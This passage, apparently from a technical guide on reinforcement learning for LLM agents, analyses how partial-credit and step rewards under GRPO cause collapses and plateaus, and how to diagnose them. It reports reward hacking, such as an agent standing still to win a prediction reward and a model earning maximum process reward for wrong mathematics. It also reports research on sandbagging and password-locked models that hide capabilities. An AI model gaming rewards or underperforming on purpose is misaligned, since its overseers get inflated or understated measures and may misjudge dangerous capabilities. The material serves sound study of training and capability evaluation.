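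At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, the extra reward was

$$r_t = 0.1\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}).$$

These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an attempt because the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, while completing an ALFWorld task earned 10. But Wang's version of GRPO normalized the rewards for individual steps across all four attempts, before they could cancel. A group could contain 200 steps, and a reward on the scale of 0.1 produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

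All eleven runs that kept this reward under standard normalization collapsed. This count excludes runs on the synthetic task, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model performed near chance even without the extra reward. On ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success at step 25, began to decline around step 45 and solved no tasks from step 85 onward. Larger groups of 8 or 16 attempts didn't prevent the collapse.

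In a replay, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Its predictions were perfect because almost nothing around it changed. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent, so a developer who checked only for valid actions would have seen an improvement.

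Wang then reduced the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01. The largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9, and every run collapsed, as the formula predicts. Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 ALFWorld tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only, standard GRPO (three runs) | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
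| Prediction reward, standard GRPO | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted only | 52.9 |
| Outcome-only, mean subtracted only | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups discarded | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward normalized separately (two runs) | 27.9, 32.1 |

Most of these variants have only one run, so small differences mean little. But the drop to almost zero is much larger than the variation between the outcome-only runs, and a second run with the prediction reward under standard GRPO also ended at 0%.

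The collapse only requires the step rewards to account for most of the variation in reward within a group, so it can happen even when some attempts score above zero. On WebShop, which gives a graded final score, the prediction reward also ruined training. The success rate on the easier version of the store was about 1%, compared with 60% without that reward.

### What carries over to subgoal rewards

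Wang rewarded the agent for predicting observations rather than for completing part of the task. An agent can predict perfectly by staying in one place and accomplishing nothing, so the easiest way to earn this reward conflicts with the task. A reward for looking up the right booking doesn't create the same conflict. The eleven collapses out of eleven are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary subgoal rewards would fail.

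The arithmetic carries over. When step rewards supply most of the variation in a group, GRPO enlarges them whether they measure prediction, tidy formatting or real progress, and reducing their weight doesn't prevent this. The effect on the agent depends on what the rewards encourage, which may be why the voice agent improved while the software agent with ungated rewards stopped submitting its work.

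Some of Wang's other runs support this distinction. When random rewards with the same variation replaced the prediction reward, success fell to 23%, but not to zero. The agent couldn't increase a random reward, so it had no particular behaviour to settle into. With a reward for recalling earlier observations, the success rate matched that of outcome-only training, even though GRPO divided that reward by the standard deviation as usual.

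### Warning signs and early withdrawal

Wang also proposed a rule for stopping a run before it collapses. The alarm goes off once all three of these conditions have occurred:

- the model's outputs have become less varied, as measured by their entropy;
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%;
- attempts last at least 95% of the maximum number of steps.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to 14 others. It flagged all three that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that didn't collapse, which later scored slightly below outcome-only training. Relying on falling entropy alone would have caused more false alarms, because entropy also fell in runs that were learning to solve the task.

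Wang tested the rule on only three collapses and never applied it to several runs that collapsed later. To use the rule with subgoal rewards, a developer would have to replace prediction accuracy with a measure of how much partial credit the agent earns. The rule's third condition would also miss an agent that stops early, such as one that submits an empty repair.

Removing the prediction reward prevented a collapse in success only when done early. In one run, Wang gradually reduced the reward's weight to zero, but success had already begun to decline when the weight was still 0.068. It did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when there was almost no prediction reward. A run with a faster schedule avoided the collapse because the weight reached zero while the success rate was still in its early rise. That run ended at 40%, compared with 50% for outcome-only training on the same measure.

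Removing the standard deviation didn't help once an agent had collapsed. Wang tried this 70 steps after one agent's first score of zero, and the agent solved nothing in the next 50 steps. Every attempt failed and every prediction was correct, so the rewards were almost identical and training had almost nothing to learn from.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The most direct remedy for the rescaling is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as VeRPO and RLOO do. RLOO also avoided the collapse in Wang's experiments. Fu and colleagues got better results on their longest word problems without the division.

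Removing the division prevented harm in Wang's study, but the prediction reward still brought no benefit. The agent completed 52.9% of tasks with it and 57.9% without it. Better-chosen step rewards may help. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards in TextWorld, a text adventure game, using a 7-billion-parameter model whose success rate was 29% before training. The table shows success rates after training.

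| Reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end, after about 10 steps | 41% | 35% |
| About every 3 steps | 29% | 55% |
| Almost every step | 58% | 55% |

With RLOO, both kinds of step reward raised success by 20 points over outcome-only reward. With PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the baseline, the less frequent step rewards gave no improvement over the untrained model, while the most frequent ones gave the best result. More frequent feedback therefore isn't reliably better, even without GRPO's rescaling.

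### Normalizing step and outcome rewards separately

A developer can also normalize the two kinds of reward separately and add the resulting advantages. If the step advantages are then given a weight of 0.1, those in the four-attempt example become +0.12, −0.15, +0.05 and −0.02. The weight doesn't cancel because it is applied after the division. But normalization still removes the size of the original differences, so tiny, meaningless differences get as much influence as large ones.

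In Wang's test, this method avoided the collapse, but the agent did worse than with outcome-only training in both runs. The separately normalized prediction reward contributed advantages of about 0.07. The version that only subtracted the mean contributed more, about 0.10, and did no harm, so the size of the contribution doesn't explain the harm. Wang's explanation is that separate normalization keeps enlarging differences as they shrink, whereas subtracting the mean lets them fade.

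Modecrua and colleagues point out that the step and outcome advantages can also conflict. With their first set of rewards, read-only calls had an average step advantage of +0.05, but adding the outcome advantage in failed attempts made the total −0.65, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. Reducing the weight of the outcome advantage and discounting later rewards raised the score from 54.0% to 56.5%, still below the 58.0% before training. Changing the rewards themselves made a much larger difference.

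### Extra credit only for successful attempts

*MUA-RL* (2025) drops step rewards and rewards an agent only for completing the whole task, so the agent gets nothing for correct formatting or valid calls alone. The drawback is that every turn of a successful attempt gets the same credit. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) keeps the outcome-only reward but varies the credit between turns.

Their agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. When its working text gets too long, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. In a successful attempt, the cited turns get a larger positive advantage. The method then compares them with similar turns in the other attempts, such as searches that returned many of the same documents:

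- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, it gets an even larger advantage.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, its negative advantage becomes larger.

Under these rules, a failed attempt can't become more likely, however many useful-looking searches it contains. The agent also can't benefit from citing everything, because turns that appear in both successful and failed attempts lose their extra credit.

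The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark. ECHO, an earlier method, gives credit only to selected turns in successful attempts.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome-only | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Summaries without turn-level credit | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit without the larger penalty for repeated failures | 26.5 | 34.9 |

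The second row is the fairest comparison for the credit rules, because summaries alone already help an agent with long tasks. Self-Credit adds 8.5 points for the smaller model and 10.1 for the larger one. The test has only 83 questions, so these gains are about seven and eight questions, though the scores are averages over three runs.

Restricting extra credit to successful attempts wasn't enough. Without the larger penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts, the smaller model searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer. A model can receive credit for searching in successful attempts and then search out of habit in attempts that make no progress.

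Self-Credit also can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because it only multiplies the outcome advantages, which are then all zero. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to make such groups less common without adding step rewards. They first train the model to produce better or worse attempts on request, then mix the two requests within each GRPO group. This improved results on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark, but it still depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally when asked for a better attempt.

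## Recognising a partial-credit plateau in training records

Three of the four experiments that distinguish the causes of a plateau need another training run, so starting with the scores from the run that stalled takes less compute. If the developer saved the result of every test for every rollout, and not only the average reward, they can use these scores to check whether the model is on a partial-credit plateau and to rule out some causes.

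### What to log

| Statistic | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Mean partial score | Average share of tests passed, over all rollouts |
| Full-solution rate | Share of rollouts that pass every test, as a separate curve |
| Score distribution | For each problem, the number of rollouts that pass 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all of the tests |
| Pass rate per test or subgoal | For each test, the share of the problem's rollouts that pass it |
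| All-fail share | Groups with no full solution, divided by all groups sampled |
| Partial credit's share of the advantage variance | Spread of rewards among failed rollouts, as a share of the total spread |
| Pass@k | The standard estimate, at several values of k such as 1, 4 and 16 |
| Whole-task attempts | Share of rollouts that try to meet every requirement |

Partial scores and full solutions need separate curves because the total reward can rise on partial credit alone. Most of the rise came from partial credit when Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained their Lua model. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published account of small training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained only on a process reward model's scores was receiving the maximum reward of 1.0 by step 1,000, whether or not its mathematics was correct.

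Some trainers discard all-fail groups, so their share has to be measured before that step. The count also has to exclude groups in which every attempt succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulated GRPO run with 6,000 problems in which the share of groups with identical outcomes rose towards 100% because the model was mastering the problems. The all-fail share also depends on group size. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that all outcomes in a group are identical as $p^N+(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the success rate and $N$ the group size. At a success rate of 20%, outcomes are identical in 41% of groups of four but only 3% of groups of sixteen.

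*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns against confusing a pooled rate with an average of rates. If 9 of 10 groups fail in one update and 10 of 90 in the next, the average of the two rates is 51%, but the pooled rate is 19% (19 of 100 groups).

To find partial credit's share of the variance, let $q$ be the share of a group's rollouts that are full solutions and $r$ the reward. Then

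$$\text{share} = \frac{(1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid \text{failed})}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

The numerator is the variance that comes from score differences among failed attempts, which outcome-only reward could not have produced. GRPO and RLOO only shift and rescale rewards within a group, so the numerator's share of the total variance is the same for their advantages. If four attempts pass 7, 7, 2 and 10 of 10 tests, the total variance is 0.0825, and differences among the three failures account for 0.0417, or 51%. If every attempt fails and the scores are unequal, the share is 100%. If all scores are equal, the share is undefined because the total variance is zero.

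If successful agents can collect different step rewards, the numerator should include the spread among successes. Comparing the variance of the outcome reward with the variance of the step rewards leaves out their covariance, which is also part of the total variance. The formula in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) includes this covariance as a third term.

A high share is normal early in training on hard problems. It becomes suspicious if it stays high while full solutions remain flat.

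Whole-task attempts are the hardest item to measure. For agents, it helps to count early stopping and failure to submit separately. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write entire software repositories, counts an early stop when the agent declares the task finished within 100 turns. GPT-5 stopped early in 13.4% of tasks and never declared the task finished in 84.5%. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% and never declared the task finished in 46.2%. Counting only empty submissions would miss most early stops. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, only 3% of early finishes contained no work.

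The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counts failed final answers from agents that completed less than 25% of their goals and left more than half of their budget unused. On very long tasks, the rate was 58.9% with the cut-off for unused budget at 40%, and 47.5% with it at 60%. For single programs, someone has to read a sample or have a language model label the programs, as Li and colleagues did with failed attempts.

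### Three invented records

The three records below are invented. In each, the policy makes 16 attempts at one problem with ten tests, and the reward for each attempt is the fraction of tests it passes.

| | Same seven tests | Scattered passes | One full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed per attempt | 7, sixteen times | 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 once, 0 fifteen times |
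| Attempts that pass each test | 16 for seven tests, 0 for three | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 1 for every test |
| Mean partial score | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| All-fail group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial credit's share of variance | Undefined | 100% | 0% |
| Estimated pass@1, pass@4, pass@16 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 6%, 25%, 100% |

If every program in a group passes the same seven tests, the policy seems to have settled on a partial answer. All rewards are equal, so the group produces no update, and reweighting the tests wouldn't change that. If the next group contained a full solution and fifteen seven-test programs, GRPO would give them the same advantages as under outcome-only reward. The danger is that partial credit penalises ambitious attempts that crash. Among fifteen seven-test programs, such an attempt would get an advantage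 of −3.87, compared with 0 under outcome-only reward.

A wrongly weighted reward, a local optimum, slow learning or a full solution beyond the model's ability could each produce this record, and so could three faulty tests. Earlier records of the same problem may help distinguish these causes. If the model used to try the general algorithm and stopped, partial credit may be why it stopped. If it never tried, lack of ability is more plausible.

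**Scattered passes.** Every test has at least one pass among the sixteen attempts, so no single test is impossible. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all ten would be the product of their pass rates, about one in 1,700. Sixteen attempts without a full solution are therefore unsurprising, and the record is better evidence of slow learning than of a settled policy.

But the passes may come from methods that can't be combined. Li and colleagues found both promising failures and dead ends in most of the all-fail groups they examined. A developer can check whether any program passes the two rarest tests together, although sixteen attempts are too few for a conclusive answer. If five attempts pass one test and four pass the other, there is an 18% chance that none passes both, even if the passes are unrelated. A developer also can't tell from the scores whether the updates, which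 come entirely from partial credit, lead towards a full solution, and would need something like the gradient probe to find out.

When a group contains one full solution and the failed attempts earn nothing, pass-rate reward and outcome-only reward give identical advantages, so partial credit can't be misleading the model in that group. The model rarely solves the problem, but either reward would reinforce the success. This suggests slow learning rather than a partial-credit plateau.

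One success in 16 attempts isn't enough to tell luck from a skill the model can repeat, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 0.2% and 30%. The successful program could also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that gaps in a test suite persist for a given task, so a wrong program that passes once will pass again. The fifteen zeros could be crashes, missing code or answers that were cut off at the length limit, which need different fixes.

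### How many attempts a hard problem needs

A model that fails a problem sixteen times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 17% on it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this uncertainty matters when developers label problems as hard. They tested a model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics problems, and called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the overlap between two lists of hard problems (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem.

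Most of the disagreement between separately trained models came from sampling, since testing the same model twice reproduced about 81% of it. Of 218 problems excluded because they had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. Performance did improve on other problems that earlier work had called unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

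### False alarms

Partial scores normally rise before the full-solution rate does. If a task has $k$ independent parts, each correct with probability $s$, the mean partial score is $s$ but the full-solution rate is $s^k$ (*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, 2026).

| Mean partial score | Full-solution rate with ten parts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
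| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 looks like a plateau, although the model is improving steadily. Real tests are rarely independent, because a correct algorithm passes all of them and a single bug can break many. Even so, a full-solution rate far below the product of the pass rates is a reason to look for conflicting methods. But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the results of models trained on addition from different random seeds still formed separate clusters under a continuous error score.

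If a faulty test rejects every correct program, the full-solution rate stays at zero however well the model learns. Running a known solution through the tests before training catches this fault, a check used in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Random errors have a milder effect. If each test result were wrong 5% of the time, a correct program would still pass a set of ten tests in about 60% of attempts. Mathematics checkers can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to re-examine rejected answers and estimate how often this happens.

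A length limit can cause what looks like a plateau when a full solution takes more text than a partial one. The full-solution rate is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the success rate among those that do. If half of the finished attempts succeed, raising the share that finish from 60% to 90% raises the full-solution rate from 30% to 45% without any improvement in reasoning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which the limit cut off about 40% of responses at first, and most of the accuracy gain in the first 100 steps came from fewer cut-offs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracks the share of outputs that hit the limit.

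The limit on answer length doesn't always explain why problems are hard for a model. When Chakma and colleagues raised that limit in testing from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the share of truncated answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the list of hard problems changed no more than it did between two tests at the same limit.

Averages can hide progress on hard problems. If the success rate on easy problems falls from 90% to 80% while the rate on an equal number of hard ones rises from 0% to 10%, the average stays at 45%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the average for such a mixture can look stagnant and then suddenly rise. Tracking a fixed set of problems, grouped by their difficulty at the start, makes the progress visible. Training batches are unsuitable for this. Chakma and colleagues point out that a problem stops contributing once all the attempts sampled for it score the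 same, so late averages may cover different problems from early ones. The starting score for each group should come from new attempts made after the problems are grouped, because a model will do slightly better on problems chosen for a single failure even if it hasn't changed.

### The order of checks

Each check below costs more than the one before it, and a developer can stop once one of them explains the flat curve.

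1. Plot partial scores and full solutions separately, for easy and hard problems. This needs only the saved scores.
2. Compute the all-fail share, the pass rate of each test, partial credit's share of the variance and the share of truncated attempts.
3. Read a few dozen of the highest-scoring failures. Verma likewise recommends checking the reward components and the model's behaviour first when the reward rises but test results fall.
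4. Run known solutions through the tests and re-examine rejected answers.
5. Sample at least 128 new attempts at the problems that seem stuck, some with a higher length limit. Even 128 failures allow a success rate of up to 2.3%.
6. Track the log-probability of a known full solution across saved copies of the model, or run a gradient probe.
7. Give the model a verified route to the solution. In *BABA-Bench*, this raised the share of cases that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed in full from 29.8% to 91.5%. Somebody has to prepare the route, and success shows that the model can follow it, not that training would have found it.
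8. Run the training experiments that change the weights or the exploration.

### Which signals researchers have validated

Wang's early-warning rule is the only one of these alarms tested on runs that were not used to set it, but it predicts a fall to zero success rather than a plateau. Chakma and colleagues fixed two of their predictions about the reliability of difficulty labels before collecting the data. Both held, but they concern how many attempts to sample, not whether a model will stall.

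There is less evidence for using the all-fail share. In two of Wang's runs, it rose before the success rate reached zero and then stayed at 100%. The rise could serve as a warning, but a share of 100% adds no information to a success rate of zero.

The diverging reward curves come from two runs in a single setting, and the Skywork result on truncation comes from training one model. Li and colleagues found their mixed groups in one early checkpoint of one model. Wang suggested monitoring the share of variance from the extra reward but logged only batch averages, so that signal is untested.

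## Whether a plateau is acceptable behaviour or hides ability

Producing only partial solutions can be acceptable when a model's attempts at full solutions usually fail and failure has serious consequences. A reliable partial result may then be the best the model can offer, and some users will want exactly that. But the reward may also have kept the model from using or learning a skill within its reach, so that its scores understate what it could do. Both can be true of the same model, since a partial result may be the best it can offer now even if a different prompt or different training would let it do more.

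### Settling for good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence people can do this in complicated situations. A person selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level. It rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He later named this way of choosing satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

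Simon also worked out the best price to accept on a given day, which is the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. To calculate it, a seller needs to know the probability of every future offer, so most sellers start high and adjust. Like an offer above that price, a partial solution is a sensible choice when it is worth more than further attempts are likely to bring.

The group's mean reward in GRPO works something like an aspiration level, because an attempt has to score above it to become more likely. But pass-rate reward keeps rising past any acceptable score, so a model that stays at 0.7 only appears to be satisficing in Simon's sense.

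Simon distinguishes acting rationally with limited abilities from increasing those abilities. The distinction applies here because a model's behaviour at a plateau can be a good choice given its current abilities even if training should not stop there.

### A script that handles 90% of the files

Suppose a company has 1,000 spreadsheets in inconsistent formats. Cleaning them by hand takes three minutes each, or 50 hours in total. A model writes a script that cleans 900 of them and lists the 100 it couldn't handle. Cleaning those by hand takes five hours, so the script saves 45 hours. A more ambitious script might clean all 1,000, but if it works only 60% of the time and otherwise scrambles dates without warning, the company has good reason to prefer the first script.

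Without the list, nobody knows which 100 files are wrong. If checking a file takes one minute, finding them takes almost 17 hours, on top of the five hours needed to clean them. An honest report that includes the list therefore saves more time than cleaning the last 100 files would. If nobody checks, the errors end up in whatever the company does with the data.

Pass-rate reward gives the script 0.9 with or without the list if the tests look only at the cleaned files. A developer who wants the list has to reward it. For example, a correctly cleaned file could earn 1, a listed file 0, and a wrong file missing from the list −4. If the chance of cleaning a file correctly is $q$, attempting it earns on average

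$$q - 4(1-q),$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above 80%. Below that, listing the file earns more. This reward could create a new plateau, because a script that lists all 1,000 files earns 0, which is more than a script earns if it makes over one unreported error for every four files it cleans.

Calling a partial result a draft doesn't make it useful. The Lua model trained by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues produced programs labelled as drafts that printed a fixed string regardless of the problem.

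### A proof with one lemma missing

Unlike cleaned files, the parts of a proof are often of little use separately. Suppose a model gets nine of a proof's ten steps right but states the other, a lemma, without proving it. A scorer that counts correct steps gives the proof 0.9, though the theorem remains unproved. The nine steps might still help a mathematician who can prove the lemma, but only if the model points out the gap.

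Now suppose the model can prove the lemma in six of ten attempts when asked for it separately, but tries to prove it in only one of 100 full proofs. If it always gets the other steps right, it completes the proof 0.6% of the time, but would complete it about 60% of the time if it always tried to prove the lemma. The reward could have caused this habit, because the scorer can mark any line of a page-long proof of the lemma wrong, whereas a model that claims the lemma is obvious loses credit for only one step.

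*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt that supplies the skill is not reasonable. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. In the proof example, a developer could ask the model to prove every lemma it uses, but could not give it the idea behind the missing one.

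A model may also lack the skill now but be able to learn it quickly from a better reward. The plateau then hides what training could achieve, even though no prompt would reveal the skill.

### Tests for unexpressed ability

| Test | What success suggests | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a complete attempt | The model had the skill but wasn't using it | Another prompt might work |
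| Sample many more attempts | Full solutions are rare but possible | The model may be avoiding attempts that would succeed |
| Fine-tune briefly on a few full solutions, then test on new problems | The skill was there or was quick to learn | The examples may be wrong or too hard to imitate |
| Change the reward | The old reward held the model back | The new reward may have its own flaws, or the run may be too short |

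It also helps to run the first two tests on a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. If the old copy sometimes proves the lemma and the trained one never does, training has suppressed or removed the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning also recovered much of it in many cases, without any good examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) likewise restored the full performance of deliberately weakened models by training on one correct example, while prompting was unreliable. However, the training also improved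 some models that had not been weakened.

An improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the skill was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, suggest measuring how much the model had to absorb from its examples. Let $\ell_i$ be its loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ its average loss on new examples once training is over. Their measure for $n$ examples is

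$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose two models start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end with 1 bit. If the first improves all at once after three examples, its total loss above the final level is 12 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its total is about 2,000 bits. The small total suggests that fine-tuning brought out an existing skill, while the large one suggests that it taught a new skill. But a model can also learn a simple rule from one example, and some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues support this use of the total with theory and toy models, so developers would still need to test it on models that have reached a plateau.

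### What a failed test shows

Even 10,000 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 0.03%, or about 300 successes in a million attempts. The failures put an upper limit on our estimate of how often this model solves the problem with this prompt, but they are weak evidence of how it would do with other prompts or after further training.

Failed fine-tuning can also lead us to underestimate a model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that when the examples were often wrong, or hard for the model to imitate, performance stayed lower no matter how many examples they used. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, fine-tuning on human solutions failed to show most of what the model could learn with hints.

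Several different failures together are more convincing than one. If the model can't prove the lemma when asked for it separately, fine-tuning on similar lemmas doesn't help, and a different reward makes no difference, it is reasonable to treat the partial proof as the best the model can do for now.

### Rewarding answers the model almost never gives

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether partial credit can teach a model something it rarely or never produces. In one task, the model had to write a particular 14-word movie quote. The outcome-only reward required the exact quote and deducted something for extra text. The partial-credit reward was

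$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{D}{n}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quote and $n$ is the length of the longer text.

The other task was a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers $(x,y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. A language model judge looked for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones were worth more because equal credit could teach the model being trained to stop after three, as Clay and colleagues point out. The correct answer received a reward of 1, and 118, which counts $(0,0)$ twice, received 0.6. The reward also included penalties for repetitive reasoning and for not presenting a final answer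 properly.

| Model and task | Before training (%) | Outcome-only reward (%) | Partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quote | 3.52 | 99.9 | Over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quote | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quote | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, quote | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

The researchers sampled 10,000 outputs per model for the quote and 128 for the mathematics problem. Partial credit made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B and on the mathematics problem. It didn't help Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the table, which never wrote the quote before or after training.

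The table supports the conclusion that partial credit can make a rare answer common. Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with almost no probability in the original model. But the starting rate of 3.9% isn't close to zero, since a group of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer almost half the time. Longer training with outcome-only reward might also have worked. Qwen2-7B started from a similar rate on the quote and made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned it almost perfectly.

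The mathematics result comes from a single problem, which the researchers used for both training and testing. A model could have earned the full reward by memorizing the answer, 117, though Clay and colleagues report that the model found valid solutions different from the one they used for fine-tuning. The researchers also knew the milestones and the most likely wrong answer in advance, which developers rarely know for thousands of problems.

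Another version of the experiment began by training the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward then rose to about 0.6 and plateaued, but it never solved the problem. The original model learned to solve it 92.2% of the time. A model would earn exactly 0.6 by always answering 118, or by reaching all five milestones and then giving some other wrong answer. The scores don't show whether the model had lost the ability to do the last step or was only avoiding the answer. Fine-tuning it on a few correct solutions to similar problems would help show which.

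### Reading a flat training curve

A flat curve shows that a model stopped improving with a particular reward, number of rollouts and length of training. Changing any of these can restart progress. On the HAS puzzles, the rate of full solutions did not start to rise until about 450 steps after the switch to outcome-only reward.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Its mathematics scores fell with 16 rollouts but started to rise again with 512. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 16 rollouts include a success about 3% of the time and 512 do so about 64% of the time, which could explain the difference. *BroRL* instead attributes it to the way each update also changes the probabilities of answers that the model didn't sample, sometimes in the wrong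 direction. This effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a training method for science and mathematics problems that uses both remedies, first training for longer and then increasing the number of rollouts.

Some plateaus are much harder to escape. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), any method that learns from outcome rewards may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the original model. Changing the reward may also reveal little. In Li and colleagues' comparison, outcome-only and pass-rate training agreed on 97% of problems.

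How thoroughly to test a plateau depends on what the result will be used for. A company that needs clean spreadsheets can accept the 90% script with its list of failures without finding out whether the model could do better. Greenblatt and colleagues are concerned with developers who test models for dangerous capabilities before release. If these developers mistake a plateau for a limit, they could release a model with too few safeguards, so they should at least try fine-tuning on good examples before concluding that the model lacks the capability.
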